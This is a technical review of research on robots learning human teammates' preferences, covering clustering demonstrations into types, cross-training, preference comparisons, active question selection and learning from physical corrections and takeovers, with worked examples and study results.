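The threat-search robot learned one number from 40 yes-or-no choices. In an assembly task, people choose among many actions at every step, so a robot that starts from scratch with each new teammate needs far more evidence. In *Efficient Model Learning for Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks*, Nikolaidis, Gu and colleagues (2014) observed that people tend to use only a few overall strategies, even when a task allows a great many. They proposed that an industrial robot learn those strategies beforehand from other people's work, then find out which one its new teammate prefers. They define a *human type* as a preference about some of the robot's actions, such as when it should drill. The robot therefore chooses from a short list of types instead of estimating a continuous weight.

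### From recorded teamwork to a few types

The method starts from recorded sequences of alternating human and robot actions. The robot's actions have to be the ones the human wanted, so the researchers suggest watching two people do the task together, or letting each person act out the robot's part.

Each type $z$ has a *transition matrix* $\theta_z$, a table that gives the probability of each action after each other action. A sequence $x$ of $l$ actions then has the probability

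$$P(x \mid z) = \prod_{j=2}^{l} \theta_z(x^j \mid x^{j-1})$$

The table covers both players, so it describes how people respond to the robot and what they expect it to do next. Because it goes back just one step, it can only approximate a rule such as "start drilling when all the screws are in".

The *hard expectation-maximisation* algorithm groups the unlabelled sequences into types. It starts with a random matrix for each type and assigns each sequence entirely to the type that makes it most probable, which is what "hard" means. It then recalculates each type's matrix by counting the transitions in the sequences assigned to it, and repeats both steps until the assignments no longer change. The result can depend on the random start, so the researchers ran the algorithm 20 times for each number of types from two to ten.

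More types always allow a closer fit, so the researchers chose the number with the *Bayesian information criterion*, which subtracts a penalty for complexity:

$$\mathrm{BIC} = \log P(\text{data}) - \frac{K}{2}\log n, \qquad K = k\,|A|\,(|A|-1)$$

Here $n$ is the number of sequences, $k$ the number of types and $|A|$ the number of different actions. The best number of types is the one with the highest score. With 54 sequences and six actions, each extra type lowers the score by about 60 units of log-probability. One unusual person who contributes three sequences of six actions supplies only 15 transitions, and a separate type would have to make each of them about 54 times more probable to offset that penalty. The criterion therefore favours common strategies and will almost never add a type for one unusual person.

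### One reward function per type

A transition matrix predicts what usually comes next, but the robot also needs a goal for when the work departs from the recordings. The researchers therefore used inverse reinforcement learning to estimate a reward function for each type. They described every state by a list of features and calculated how much of each feature people of that type accumulated on average, with later steps discounted. The algorithm starts with a random robot policy and compares its feature totals with the human ones. It uses the difference to set new reward weights, which favour the features the policy has too little of. It then finds the best policy for those weights, adds it to the collection and finds the mixture of policies whose totals are closest to the human ones. It repeats these steps until the gap is small. The final reward function averages the weights from the second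 half of the rounds, because the early ones are poor.

The robot then plans with a *mixed-observability Markov decision process*, a POMDP that separates what the robot can see from what it can't. The visible part, $x$, is the progress of the task, and the hidden part, $y$, is the teammate's type. After the robot takes action $a^R$, reaches $x'$ and receives observation $o$, its new belief is

$$b'(y') = \eta\, O(x', y', a^R, o) \sum_{y} T_x(x, y, a^R, x')\, T_y(x, y, a^R, x', y')\, b(y)$$

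$O$ is the probability of the observation, $T_x$ is the probability of the visible change, $T_y$ is the probability of a change of type, and $\eta$ makes the beliefs add up to one. Separating the type from the visible state saves a great deal of computation, because the belief consists of only four numbers, one per type, even though four types and 726 visible states make 2,904 combinations. The researchers used an approximate solver called SARSOP, which plans only for a sample of the beliefs that the robot could reach.

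### Three actions from a new teammate

In an invented drilling task, suppose the robot has learned two types. "Safe" teammates want every screw in place before the robot drills, and "efficient" ones want it to drill each screw straight away. Their transition matrices contain these probabilities:

| Transition | Safe | Efficient |
|---|---|---|
| Drill after placing a screw | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Pause after placing a screw | 0.7 | 0.1 |
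| Place a screw after drilling | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Pause after drilling | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The robot starts by giving a new teammate a 50 per cent chance of being the efficient type. The teammate demonstrates both roles, placing a screw first, as everyone does. The teammate then drills, which raises the robot's estimate to 75 per cent, and places another screw, which raises it to 92 per cent. A pause then lowers it to 63 per cent, since efficient teammates rarely pause when a placed screw still needs drilling.

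The real task begins, and the teammate places a screw. Suppose that drilling at once is worth 1 to an efficient teammate and −2 to a safe one, while waiting is worth 0 to either. Drilling has an expected value of $0.63 - 2 \times 0.37$, or about −0.1, so the robot waits. Without the pause in the demonstration, the value would have been about 0.77 and the robot would have drilled. A robot that acted only on the more likely type would drill in both cases. The actual solver also looks further ahead, so it can account for what the robot might learn by waiting.

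### Drilling screws and finishing a box

The researchers tested the method with 18 people and a real robot on a task much like this one. Each person gave three demonstrations with the roles reversed, so that the person drilled and the robot placed the screws. The robot's placements followed the same order as the person's own in 88 per cent of cases, which the researchers considered close enough to use the data.

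Nikolaidis and colleagues left out one participant at a time and clustered the sequences of the other 17. Every run produced a safe type and an efficient type. An expert who did not know how the algorithm worked had labelled the participants by hand, and the algorithm's classification matched the expert's 96.5 per cent of the time. The researchers attribute this agreement to a clear separation between the two groups, so it is weak evidence of how well the algorithm would classify people on tasks where strategies overlap. In simulated runs, the learned types and reward functions performed about as well as ones an expert had worked out by hand.

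In a second task, a robot held a box while a person refinished its sides. A small demonstration used types learned from six people. When the worker walked to the right, the robot became more confident that they wanted to start with the right side, but it kept still. When the worker then moved left, the robot revised its belief and brought the left side within reach.

The 2015 version, *Efficient Model Learning from Joint-Action Demonstrations for Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks* (Nikolaidis, Ramakrishnan and colleagues), tested the box task more thoroughly. It replaced the Bayesian information criterion with a simpler rule, which stops adding types once another would not make the clusters much tighter. Demonstrations from 15 people gave four types, according to whether the robot moved the box left or right and whether it lowered and tilted it. Another 36 people then worked with the physical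 robot in three ways, directing it by voice, letting it act on reward functions written by an expert, or letting it act on the learned ones. The analysis covers 30 of them, because two left part of a survey blank and the researchers dropped four more to keep the groups equal.

Participants agreed more strongly that the robot anticipated their actions when it used the learned model than when they directed it themselves (p < 0.01). They also found the robot more responsive with the learned model than with the expert's reward functions (p = 0.01), though they rated the two similarly on intelligence, accuracy and trustworthiness. The researchers suspect that the expert grouped people too crudely, by where they ended up standing, whereas the algorithm used the whole sequence of actions.

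The task took an average of 103 seconds with the learned model, 111 with the expert's model and 107 under voice control. The differences were not statistically significant, but times varied far less with the learned model than under voice control (a standard deviation of 8 seconds against 33). In a later breakdown by position, people were faster with voice control when the right movement was obvious, and slower in two of the harder positions. Some participants preferred to be in charge, and those who did well with voice control tended to like it more.

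The experimenters told participants where to stand, and the best position for the box depended largely on where they stood. The study therefore shows that a robot can recognise which of four situations it is in and respond well, but it is weaker evidence that four types could cover people's personal tastes.

### Finer groups in furniture assembly

In the drilling data, the order in which people placed the screws didn't affect the types. A robot that fetches parts has to account for such details. In *Two-Stage Clustering of Human Preferences for Action Prediction in Assembly Tasks*, Nemlekar, Modi and colleagues (2021) therefore grouped people twice, first by the order of the main stages and then by how they carried out each stage.

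The researchers recruited 20 people to assemble an IKEA bookcase and analysed the 18 who finished. Assembly required 32 connections, which participants could make in more than $24!$ orders. The researchers call the connections *primary actions*, which the person must perform, and the fetching of parts *secondary actions*, which a robot could take over. They merged consecutive connections that need the same parts into one *event*, such as "attach the shelves". Two people who attach the same shelves in a different order therefore have the same event sequence. Their order doesn't affect the robot's task, because it has to bring a shelf in either case.

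The researchers compared two sequences by counting the fewest changes needed to turn one into the other. A change adds an item, deletes one or shifts one to a neighbouring empty position. They found three high-level groups. People who attached all the shelves in one go formed two low-level groups. One group fixed all the shelves on one side before doing the other side, and the other fixed both sides of a shelf before taking the next.

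To predict which part a new person will need, the method first finds the most probable high-level group, given the events so far, and then the most probable low-level group within the current event. The researchers tested it on each participant in turn, using groups learned from the others:

| Basis for the groups | Accuracy in predicting the next secondary action |
|---|---|
| Individual connections | 69.3% |
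| Events | 79.6% |
| Events, then actions within each event | 82.0% |

Both improvements were statistically significant, but the switch to events brought most of the gain. Describing actions by what the robot must do about them seems to matter more than adding a second level.

These predictions were made from recordings, with no robot involved. The researchers also compared play with and without automatic help in an online assembly game. Of 80 people recruited, 52 completed everything, and they finished about 17 per cent faster with help (p = 0.036). The game was so simple that its players all fell into a single high-level group, so it hardly tested the two-stage idea. In a demonstration, a physical robot arm brought bookcase parts to two people while an experimenter typed in each action the people took.

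### From a short task to a longer one

All these methods need demonstrations of the same task the robot will help with, which are tedious to give if the task is long. In *Towards Transferring Human Preferences from Canonical to Actual Assembly Tasks*, Nemlekar, Guan and colleagues (2021) asked whether a robot could learn a person's preference from a short *canonical task* and apply it to a longer one. Their canonical task had 6 steps and took just under 4 minutes. The longer task, assembling a model aeroplane, had 17 steps and took almost 9 minutes.

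A preference for "propellers last" can't transfer to a task without propellers, so the researchers used six features that make sense in both. Two reward staying with the same part or the same tool. The other four concern when people do the hard work. If $\psi$ is the fraction of the task completed and $\varepsilon(a)$ the effort that action $a$ requires, the features are

$$\phi_{\text{early}} = (1-\psi)\,\varepsilon(a), \qquad \phi_{\text{late}} = \psi\,\varepsilon(a)$$

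with one pair for physical effort and one for mental effort. Someone with a large weight on the late physical feature gains most by leaving strenuous actions to the end. The method estimates the six weights from the short task by *maximum-entropy* inverse reinforcement learning, which matches the features of the demonstration while assuming as little else as possible. It then uses the same weights to predict the order of work in the long task.

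With 19 graduate students, the method predicted the next action correctly 86.6 per cent of the time, against 54.3 per cent for a random choice among the possible actions. A reward function with random weights on the same features reached 82.8 per cent. The gap of about four points was significant (p = 0.008), but most of the accuracy evidently came from the features and the constraints of the task, not from what the robot had learned about the person. The personal weights helped most at the start, when people had three actions to choose from. The method predicted the first action correctly for 11 of the 19 participants, compared with about 6 expected by chance.

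Even with the short task, participants still had to try the actions of the long task and rate the effort each one took. No robot acted on the predictions, so the study does not show whether a teammate would notice a four-point difference in accuracy.

### Swapping roles with the robot

A robot can also learn about one person directly, without types, by practising with them. People in teams sometimes swap jobs for a while to learn what their colleagues need. *Human-Robot Cross-Training* (Nikolaidis and Shah, 2013) turns this practice into an algorithm with two alternating phases.

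In the *forward phase*, both keep their normal roles, so here the person places screws and the robot drills. The robot counts what the person does in each situation and updates its transition probabilities. The designer decides how many imaginary observations the starting estimate is worth. If the starting estimate gives two placements equal odds and the person then makes the same placement three times, the estimate for that placement rises from 50 to 62 per cent when the starting estimate counts as 10 observations, and to 80 per cent when it counts as two.

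In the *rotation phase*, they swap. The person drills as they would like the robot to, and the robot places screws as it expects the person to. For every state $s$ in which the person takes action $a$, the robot adds a fixed bonus $r$ to its reward:

$$R(s,a) \leftarrow R(s,a) + r$$

The robot then recalculates its policy before the next round. When the person takes a turn at drilling, the robot gets direct evidence of what they want it to do, which it might never get from watching them place screws. The person can also adapt to the robot between rounds.

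Thirty-six people trained in a virtual environment and then did the task with a physical robot. Half cross-trained. The others kept their normal role and rated each robot action as good, neutral or bad, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm used these ratings as its reward. The researchers made sure the robot's starting policy clearly differed from the preference each person had described.

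After training, the robot's policy matched 96 per cent of the drilling actions that the cross-trained participants wanted, against 75 per cent in the other group (p < 0.01). In the physical task, the cross-trained group agreed more strongly that the robot had followed their preferences (4.74 against 3.12 on a five-point scale) and trusted it more. Nikolaidis and Shah compared how smoothly the pairs worked only for the 20 people who wanted to place the next screw while the robot drilled the last one. Person and robot moved at the same time for 5.4 seconds with cross-training and 3.2 without. Cross-trained participants waited 7.2 seconds for the robot, against 10.2 in the other group, a reduction of 29 per cent. The published figure of 41 per cent corresponds to the increase from 7.2 to 10.2. The researchers could not measure training time reliably, though swapping roles was slightly slower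 than giving ratings.

According to the overview by Nikolaidis and colleagues, the main drawback of cross-training is that complex tasks need a tedious number of rounds. Cross-training also gives the robot little guidance outside the situations that came up in practice. In the 2014 work on types, researchers tested this in simulation by replaying each participant's placements with some replaced by random ones. They ran 100 simulated executions per participant at each level of randomness. With no random placements, cross-training and the type-based method earned similar rewards. As the randomness grew, the cross-trained policy did worse, while the type-based one continued to do well because its reward function drew on data from everyone of the same type. The test favored the type-based method in one respect, because the simulated people departed only from their usual order of placement and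 never from their type.

### Learning timing and movement over several cycles

Cuellar, Hagenow and Shah (2026), in *Multi-Cycle Spatio-Temporal Adaptation in Human-Robot Teaming*, also build an individual model over repeated rounds, but start it from data about other people and never swap roles. Their system, RAPIDDS, learns how long a teammate takes over each job and where they move while doing it. Before every cycle, it looks for the plan with the lowest value of

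$$z_t + \gamma z_s + \lambda z_d$$

where $z_t$ is the expected time to finish, $z_s$ a penalty for bringing the robot close to the person, and $z_d$ a term that favours giving people jobs they have rarely done. The weight $\lambda$ is positive in early cycles, so that the robot sees the person do a variety of jobs, and later drops to zero.

After each job, the system uses a Bayesian update to revise its estimates of the mean and variance of the person's working time. It also estimates a penalty at many points in the room, which is highest where the person's hand or body usually passes and falls exponentially with distance. Each observed movement shifts this map of penalties from the average of earlier people towards the individual.

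The planner then tries many schedules, keeps the better ones and varies them by swapping jobs, changing their order or making the robot wait. A *diffusion model* proposes paths for the robot by gradually refining random noise, and the planner steers the model towards quick paths that keep clear of the person.

The first test was an entirely simulated game in which two players fetch objects. Four scripted teammates each moved either fast or slowly, and either through the middle or round the outside. Over 16 cycles, repeated 20 times, the full system was compared with a version that learned only movement and one that learned only timing. It found more efficient plans than the movement-only version with three of the four teammates, and more efficient plans than the timing-only version with two. It did at least as well in the other cases.

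The second test used a physical seven-jointed robot arm in a painting task. The person releases a vice and secures the workpiece, the robot mixes paint from a left and a right tray, and either can do the final brushing. When a left-handed person is securing the workpiece, they get in the way of a robot working at the left tray. The robot must choose its mixing order before it can see which hand the person will use, so it can only choose correctly by remembering earlier cycles. Its behaviour in the first cycle depends on $\gamma$. At a low value it risks colliding with the person's movements, at a moderate value it takes a slower and wider path, and at a high value it stops until the person has finished. After learning that the person uses the left hand, it goes to the left tray first in all three cases and loses no time.

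Thirty-two people did seven rounds with each of four systems, which adapted to movement, timing, both, or neither. Between the first round and the average of the last three, adapting to movement significantly reduced the penalty for being too close (p < 0.001), and adapting to timing reduced the time penalty (p < 0.005). Participants preferred the systems that adapted to movement (p < 0.005) and found that they got in their way less.

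The researchers had trained participants to use a particular hand and to brush quickly or slowly. This gave them a known pattern to recover, as in a simulation, but the robot learned a habit participants had been taught rather than something they wanted from the robot. The closest thing to such a preference in RAPIDDS is $\gamma$, which sets how much time can be lost to gain distance. Cuellar and colleagues kept $\gamma$ fixed, although some participants seemed more comfortable near the robot than others.

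### The teammate who fits no type, or changes

In the bookcase study, accuracy dropped for participants who belonged to none of the groups. For each group, the method estimates the probability of a participant's sequence of events as the share of group members who followed exactly the same sequence up to that point. If nobody did, the probability is zero for every group and the robot can only guess. Transition matrices built from plain counts have a similar weakness, because the robot rules out a type as soon as the person makes one transition that nobody of that type made. Giving unseen transitions a small probability would prevent this, but the person may still fit none of the types. Nikolaidis and colleagues (2015) suggest that the robot start with the policy for the nearest type and then refine it for the individual.

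People can also change their preferences, as eight of the 36 participants in the cross-training experiment did during training. The mixed-observability model can allow for this through $T_y$, the probability of a change of type. Suppose that, after a long history, the robot assigns a 99.99 per cent probability to its teammate being efficient, but the teammate starts taking actions that are seven times as likely for the safe type. If the robot assumes that types never change, it needs five such actions before it favours the safe type. If it allows a 5 per cent chance of a switch in either direction at every step, it needs two. The drawback is that the robot can never be fully certain of a teammate's type, and a couple of slips by the teammate will mislead it.

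Nikolaidis and Shah propose to detect changes in a person's preference with the *entropy rate*, which measures how uncertain the robot is about the person's next action. It normally falls as the person and robot practise together. Among people who cross-trained, it differed significantly after the last round between those who had kept their preference and those who had switched. An unexpected value might therefore indicate that the person has changed their mind or made a mistake.

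Some people change their behavior in response to what the robot does. In one model from the overview by Nikolaidis and colleagues, the teammate remembers only the last few steps, infers the robot's plan from them, and may switch to that plan. The robot can treat the probability of switching, called the person's *adaptability*, as the hidden type. The robot arm in the two-bottle task estimated its user's adaptability to decide whether to lead or give way. Teams performed better with this robot than with one that always adapted to the person, and trust was similar.

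A robot that only watches can misread why a person does something unexpected. In the aeroplane study, one participant liked to do mentally demanding work early but left the propeller hub until last, apparently because they feared breaking the propellers. None of the six features represents fragility. Nemlekar and colleagues suggest that the robot should detect where its predictions fail like this and ask the person about it.

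## Asking for comparisons and learning from corrections

A robot that only watches its teammate has to wait for them to do something that reveals their preferences. It can often learn faster by asking the teammate to judge its behaviour, and the teammate can also correct it without being asked. Judgements and corrections are more direct evidence than the teammate's own actions of what they want from the robot, because they are about what the robot does.

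In *reinforcement learning*, an agent improves its policy by trial and error, guided by a reward. *Preference-based reinforcement learning* is meant for tasks where that reward is hard to write down. The robot shows a person two short recordings of behaviour, called *trajectory segments*, and asks which they prefer. It fits a reward function to the answers, trains its policy on that function, and asks more questions.

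Bhambri, Verma and colleagues (2023), in *Incorporating Human Flexibility through Reward Preferences in Human-AI Teaming*, use the standard formula for the probability that a person prefers segment $\sigma^0$ to segment $\sigma^1$:

$$p = \frac{e^{G_0}}{e^{G_0} + e^{G_1}}$$

Here $G_0$ and $G_1$ are the estimated rewards of the two segments, each summed over the segment's steps. A neural network with adjustable parameters $\psi$ produces the estimates. The formula is the *Bradley–Terry model*, from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons. It is also the Boltzmann rule when the options are two whole segments and $\beta$ is 1.

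Training adjusts $\psi$ to reduce the *cross-entropy loss*, averaged over all the answers so far:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\left[\,y \log p + (1-y) \log (1-p)\,\right]$$

The label $y$ is 1 if the person chose the first segment and 0 if they chose the second.

Suppose a robot's car can overtake its teammate's car through the right lane or the middle lane, and each recording lasts four steps. The current reward estimates for the right lane are 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.3, a total of 1.5. Those for the middle lane are 0.5, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4, a total of 2.0. The formula gives the right lane a 38 per cent chance of being the favourite. If the teammate picks it, the loss is $-\log 0.38$, or about 0.97. Training then raises the rewards in the right-lane recording and lowers those in the middle-lane recording. If the totals move to 2.1 and 1.4, the probability rises to 67 per cent and the loss falls to 0.40.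 If the teammate had picked the middle lane instead, the initial loss would have been only 0.47 and the adjustment smaller, because the reward estimates already favoured that lane.

The robot cannot tell from a single choice which of the four steps made the difference. It needs many comparisons to work that out, and segments in Bhambri and colleagues' experiments could last 50 steps. Comparisons also cannot determine the overall level of the reward, because adding the same amount to every step of two equally long segments does not change the formula's result.

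### When the judge is also a teammate

In earlier work of this kind, the person judged recordings but took no part in them. Bhambri and colleagues made the person the robot's teammate as well. They start from the assistance game, but their robot gets no reward from the environment and has to learn both the task and the teammate's preferences from comparisons.

Each recording now shows two players, so the robot needs a source for the human teammate's actions. The teammate could play along throughout training, but training may take millions of steps. The robot could instead simulate the teammate's actions, but if it does this badly, the teammate would be comparing two recordings of a partner who doesn't act like them.

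*Human flexibility* is the number of different policies that the teammate is willing to follow. A cook who will only fetch a bowl from the dispenser has one policy, and a cook who will also take a bowl from the robot has two. Bhambri and colleagues require the robot to work well with every one of the teammate's policies, so a more flexible teammate makes the robot's task harder. If the robot only had to suit one policy of its choice, flexibility would presumably make the task easier. The paper's printed definition sets the number of policies equal to $\epsilon - 1$, which gives a person with one policy an $\epsilon$ of 2, but elsewhere the paper gives the same person an $\epsilon$ of 0 or 1. Only the number of policies matters for the experiments.

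*Access to the human policy* is the share of training episodes in which the robot can get the teammate's real actions. The easiest case, called *Specified Orchestration*, combines one human policy with full access. The teammate is then a predictable part of the environment, so the robot only has to learn the reward and its own policy. Bhambri and colleagues treat these results as a loose upper bound on what the robot could achieve with less information.

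They tested this in two groups of simulated tasks. In the first, the robot's car has to overtake the teammate's on a three-lane highway and merge back into the teammate's lane. In one version, the teammate wants it to pass through the far-right lane rather than the middle one. In the second group, the two players control one body together in MuJoCo, a physics engine. The human moves a walking figure's right leg and the robot moves its left, or the human moves the front joint of a running "cheetah" and the robot moves the back one. Control of an ant, a hopper and a swimmer is split similarly, and neither player can do the task alone.

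The researchers adapted three existing algorithms. PEBBLE first lets the robot explore widely without reward. It then trains the robot on the learned reward and recalculates the reward of every stored experience whenever the reward function changes. RUNE adds a bonus for exploring where several reward estimates disagree. SURF creates extra training data from unlabelled pairs whose answer the reward function already predicts with confidence.

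No people took part in these simulations. A program answered every question by choosing the segment with the higher true reward, so it never made a mistake. To generate the human's actions, the researchers trained one agent to control both halves of the team and used only the human half. In the MuJoCo tasks, the true reward was the software's built-in one, so the robot was learning to move the body well, which has little to do with personal preference. The highway rewards, which the researchers wrote and which depend on the lane, are more like personal preferences.

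The results are averages over three runs. With full access, the team did worse when the simulated human picked one of three policies at random for each episode than when it had a single policy, and the drop was larger for the cheetah than on the highway. With no access, the robot filled in random actions for the human, and all three algorithms did much worse. With partial access (50 per cent on the highway and 10 per cent for the cheetah), performance fell sharply as soon as the real actions ran out. The researchers tested the other four bodies only with one fully known policy, and RUNE consistently did better than PEBBLE and SURF in those tests.

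Random actions are a very poor guess at what a teammate will do. In a walking figure, the right leg would jerk about while the left tried to walk. The experiments therefore show that the robot needs some reasonable model of its partner before it can learn from comparisons, but they don't show that it needs complete access. Bhambri and colleagues suggest training a model to imitate the human's recorded actions, but leave this for future work. Three runs are also too few to say much about small differences between the algorithms.

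### Twenty cooks and a bowl

The same paper reports a study with 20 people that tested the idea of flexibility rather than a robot that learns. Participants made onion soup alongside a helper agent in a version of Overcooked. In the adaptive case, the instructions told them to adapt to the helper and let them choose any action. In the rigid case, they followed a plan, and the screen highlighted the next action in red.

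Everyone finished the task in the rigid case. In the adaptive case, six people adapted by taking the bowl from the passing station, and only two of them finished. Ten others fetched a bowl from the dispenser instead, and all finished. The paper does not account for the other four of the 20 participants. If none of those four finished, the completion rate was 60 per cent. The 50 per cent given in the paper's introduction counts only the ten who did not adapt.

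People took an average of 93 seconds in the adaptive case and 46 in the rigid one. For the whole session, the appendix gives 121 and 76 seconds in its text but 112 and 81 in its table. The difference between the two cases was statistically significant (p = 0.043). Participants also compared the mental demand of the two cases on a seven-point scale, where 1 meant that the adaptive case was far more demanding and 4 meant no difference. The average was 3.1, so they found the adaptive case somewhat more demanding.

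The red highlighting could explain much of the time saved, because following highlighted instructions leaves little to decide and is unsurprisingly easier than working out what a partner is about to do. The ten people who fetched their own bowl, despite instructions to adapt, are better evidence that people prefer to work their own way.

### Choosing which question to ask

The simulated teammates of Bhambri and colleagues answered up to 800 questions on the highway and 1,400 for each MuJoCo body. Few real people would put up with that. As Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, points out, a comparison carries little information, because the robot sees one choice instead of an action at every step of a demonstration. In *active preference learning*, the robot therefore picks the questions from which it expects to learn the most. It measures this by the *information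 gain*,

$$f(\xi_A, \xi_B) = H(w) - \mathbb{E}_I\left[H(w \mid I)\right]$$

where $\xi_A$ and $\xi_B$ are the two trajectories, $w$ the teammate's reward weights and $I$ the answer. The entropy $H$ measures how uncertain the robot's belief is, so the formula gives the average drop in uncertainty that an answer would bring.

A good question is one that different kinds of people would answer differently and with confidence. Suppose a delivery robot assigns equal probability to its teammate disliking asphalt and disliking grass, which is one bit of uncertainty. If it offers two paved routes of different lengths, either kind of teammate will choose the shorter one 90 per cent of the time, so the robot learns nothing. If it offers two routes that each kind of teammate finds equally good, it can't predict the answer, but it still learns nothing. If it offers one route over asphalt and one over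 grass, a teammate who dislikes asphalt picks the grass 90 per cent of the time and one who dislikes grass picks it 10 per cent of the time, so the robot gains 0.53 bits of information.

Finding such a pair is difficult because there are so many possible trajectories. *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) handles this with two nested searches. In the inner search, the robot samples sets of weights from its belief and keeps the ones that differ most from each other. It plans the best trajectory for each set and calculates the information gain for every pair of trajectories. The outer search changes the imagined surroundings, for example by turning grass into gravel, and runs the inner search again. Changing the surroundings matters because in a town where every road is paved, no comparison of routes can reveal what someone thinks of grass. The outer search uses *Bayesian optimisation*,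 which predicts from the results so far which surroundings are worth trying next.

Tung and colleagues first tested this on ten simulated users per task, each with known weights. They measured accuracy as the correlation between the true and estimated rewards, where 1 is perfect. CRED reached 0.998 in a Moon-landing game, 0.979 for a robot arm that carries coffee over a cluttered table, and 0.906 for the delivery robot. A simpler method, which planned only for the average of the robot's belief, levelled off at about 0.6.

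Twenty-five people then answered six questions per task with each of three methods. These are the median results:

| Method | Accuracy, tabletop | Accuracy, delivery | Mental workload | Ease of choosing (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRED | 0.97 | 0.78 | 1.83 | 6.0 |
| Random trajectories in random surroundings | 0.75 | 0.57 | 2.67 | 4.5 |
| Planning for the average belief | 0.51 | 0.38 | 2.33 | 5.0 |

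CRED was significantly more accurate than both alternatives, except that its lead over random trajectories in the tabletop task was not significant. In the simulated delivery task, random trajectories had done about as well as CRED, but Tung and colleagues report that people found them hard to interpret, partly because random trajectories don't have to reach the goal. Every CRED trajectory is the best one for some possible person, which may be why people found it easier to choose between them.

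The experimenters told participants which preference to express, such as keeping the coffee away from electronics. This gave the experimenters true weights to compare with the estimates, but the study doesn't show how well the method finds people's own preferences, which may be vaguer.

### Asking about what earlier teaching missed

CRED begins with no information about the teammate, but a robot has often already seen some demonstrations, and these can mislead it. Someone who shows a robot how to carry coffee may concentrate on keeping the mug upright and forget to keep it away from people. The robot may conclude that the person doesn't mind a mug near their face. It then has to use its first few questions to correct this error.

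Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, deal with this by sorting the task's features into three groups before the robot asks any questions. For features the person taught well, the method keeps the estimates from the demonstrations. For features the person neglected, it discards the estimates and starts again without assumptions about their weights. It assumes that features with no bearing on the task, such as the distance to an apple, have weights near zero. The remaining uncertainty is all about the neglected features, so the information-gain formula automatically selects questions about them.

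The robot can also tell the person what it is unsure about and ask them to focus on that. To allow for the effect of this explanation on the answer, Merker and colleagues give each feature $l$ its own rationality parameter in the Bradley–Terry formula:

$$P(\xi_A \succ \xi_B) = \frac{\exp\left(\sum_l \beta_l w_l \phi_l(\xi_A)\right)}{\exp\left(\sum_l \beta_l w_l \phi_l(\xi_A)\right) + \exp\left(\sum_l \beta_l w_l \phi_l(\xi_B)\right)}$$

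Here $\phi_l$ is the trajectory's total for feature $l$. If the person ignores a feature, its $\beta_l$ is zero, so the feature has no effect on the answer.

In simulations with a robot arm, the corrected starting belief gave rewards 13.0 per cent higher than the standard method after five questions, and 11.3 per cent higher after ten. The largest gap, 30.8 per cent, came after four questions in a task where the demonstrations had neglected both the distance to a person and whether a utensil pointed at them.

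Explanations helped less reliably in the simulations. When only one feature had been neglected, they helped at first, but results got worse with further questions. A person who thinks only about distance reveals nothing about how much distance they would give up to keep the mug level.

In a study with 12 people and ten questions per task, both the corrected belief and the explanations significantly improved the learned reward (p < 0.001 for each), and they worked best together. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer, but participants did not significantly prefer having them, and one said they liked balancing the features themselves. The researchers gave the robot the correct grouping of features in every condition, so the study tested the questions only after a perfect diagnosis. In the simulations, where the robot had to make the diagnosis itself, it sometimes discarded good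 information by treating a well-taught feature as neglected.

### A push as an answer

A teammate who dislikes what the robot is doing may not wait for a question. Suppose a robot arm carries a mug to a table, higher up than the person beside it would like, and they push the arm down. Conventional controllers treat the push as a disturbance. The arm gives way and then goes back to its planned path, so the person has to push again. Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, argued that the push is information about how the robot should do the task. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, extended this work and wrote the person's reward as

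$$R = \theta \cdot \phi - \lambda \lVert u_h \rVert^2$$

where $\phi$ lists the features, $\theta$ holds the hidden weights, $u_h$ is the force that the human applies and $\lambda$ is a positive constant. The last term is the cost of the human's effort. In this model, people want the robot to do the task their way without their help, and they push only when the improvement is worth the trouble.

This is again a POMDP, with the pushes as observations, but an exact solution would take far too long for an arm that has to react at once. The researchers therefore reduce each push to a comparison between two trajectories. One is the robot's planned trajectory, $\xi_r$, and the other is the trajectory $\xi_h$ that results from bending the plan in the direction of the push. The robot then changes its weights in proportion to the difference between their feature totals:

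$$\hat\theta \leftarrow \hat\theta + \alpha\left(\Phi(\xi_h) - \Phi(\xi_r)\right)$$

The step size $\alpha$ sets how much the robot learns from one push. If the person had chosen $\xi_h$ over $\xi_r$ in answer to a question, a training step with the Bradley–Terry formula would have moved the weights in the same direction.

People rarely push in exactly the direction they intend. Suppose a push raises the trajectory's closeness-to-table score from 0.3 to 0.7, but also tilts the mug, lowering its uprightness score from 0.9 to 0.8. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the weight on closeness goes up by 0.20 and the weight on keeping the mug upright goes down by 0.05. After a few such pushes, the robot may start to spill coffee. Losey and colleagues prevent this by updating only the feature that best matches the push, here closeness to the table. If the feature the person meant to change isn't on the robot's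 list, the robot will update the wrong one.

In simulation, the quick update did almost exactly as well as a slow offline solution of the full problem, and better than an arm that only gave way or one that only bent its current path. In two user studies, people corrected a physical seven-jointed arm that had started with the wrong weights. They taught it mid-task and preferred it to an arm that didn't learn. Because the robot learns a reward function and not just a new path, a push towards one table can also bring it closer to the next one.

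A robot can't tell from a push whether it has made a mistake or merely has different priorities from the person. Someone might push the arm because the coffee is about to spill or because they like it lower, and the robot makes the same kind of update in both cases. *Physical Interaction as Communication* learns from each push separately, but *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) argues that people often need several connected pushes to fix an intricate movement, and that a robot loses information by treating them as independent. Corrections can also be non-physical, like those the building assistant of Laidlaw and colleagues learns from in a world of blocks.

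### Turning one takeover into several comparisons

A human can also briefly take over the controls and show the robot what to do instead. Robots usually learn from a takeover by imitating what the human did in that situation. But a careful supervisor takes over before anything goes wrong, so the robot never sees what to do in the dangerous situations that would have followed.

Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, fill this gap with predictions. Before the robot acts, a simulator predicts its path over the next ten steps if it keeps repeating its proposed action, and shows that path on the screen. If the path ends in a crash, the human takes over. The method then assumes that the human's action $a^+$ would have been better than the robot's action $a^-$ in the current state and in each of the next $L$ predicted states, so a single takeover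 yields several comparisons.

The robot never fits a reward function to these comparisons. It adjusts its policy $\pi$ directly by reducing a loss for each one, which has the form

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} = \log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi(a^- \mid s)}{\pi(a^+ \mid s)}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

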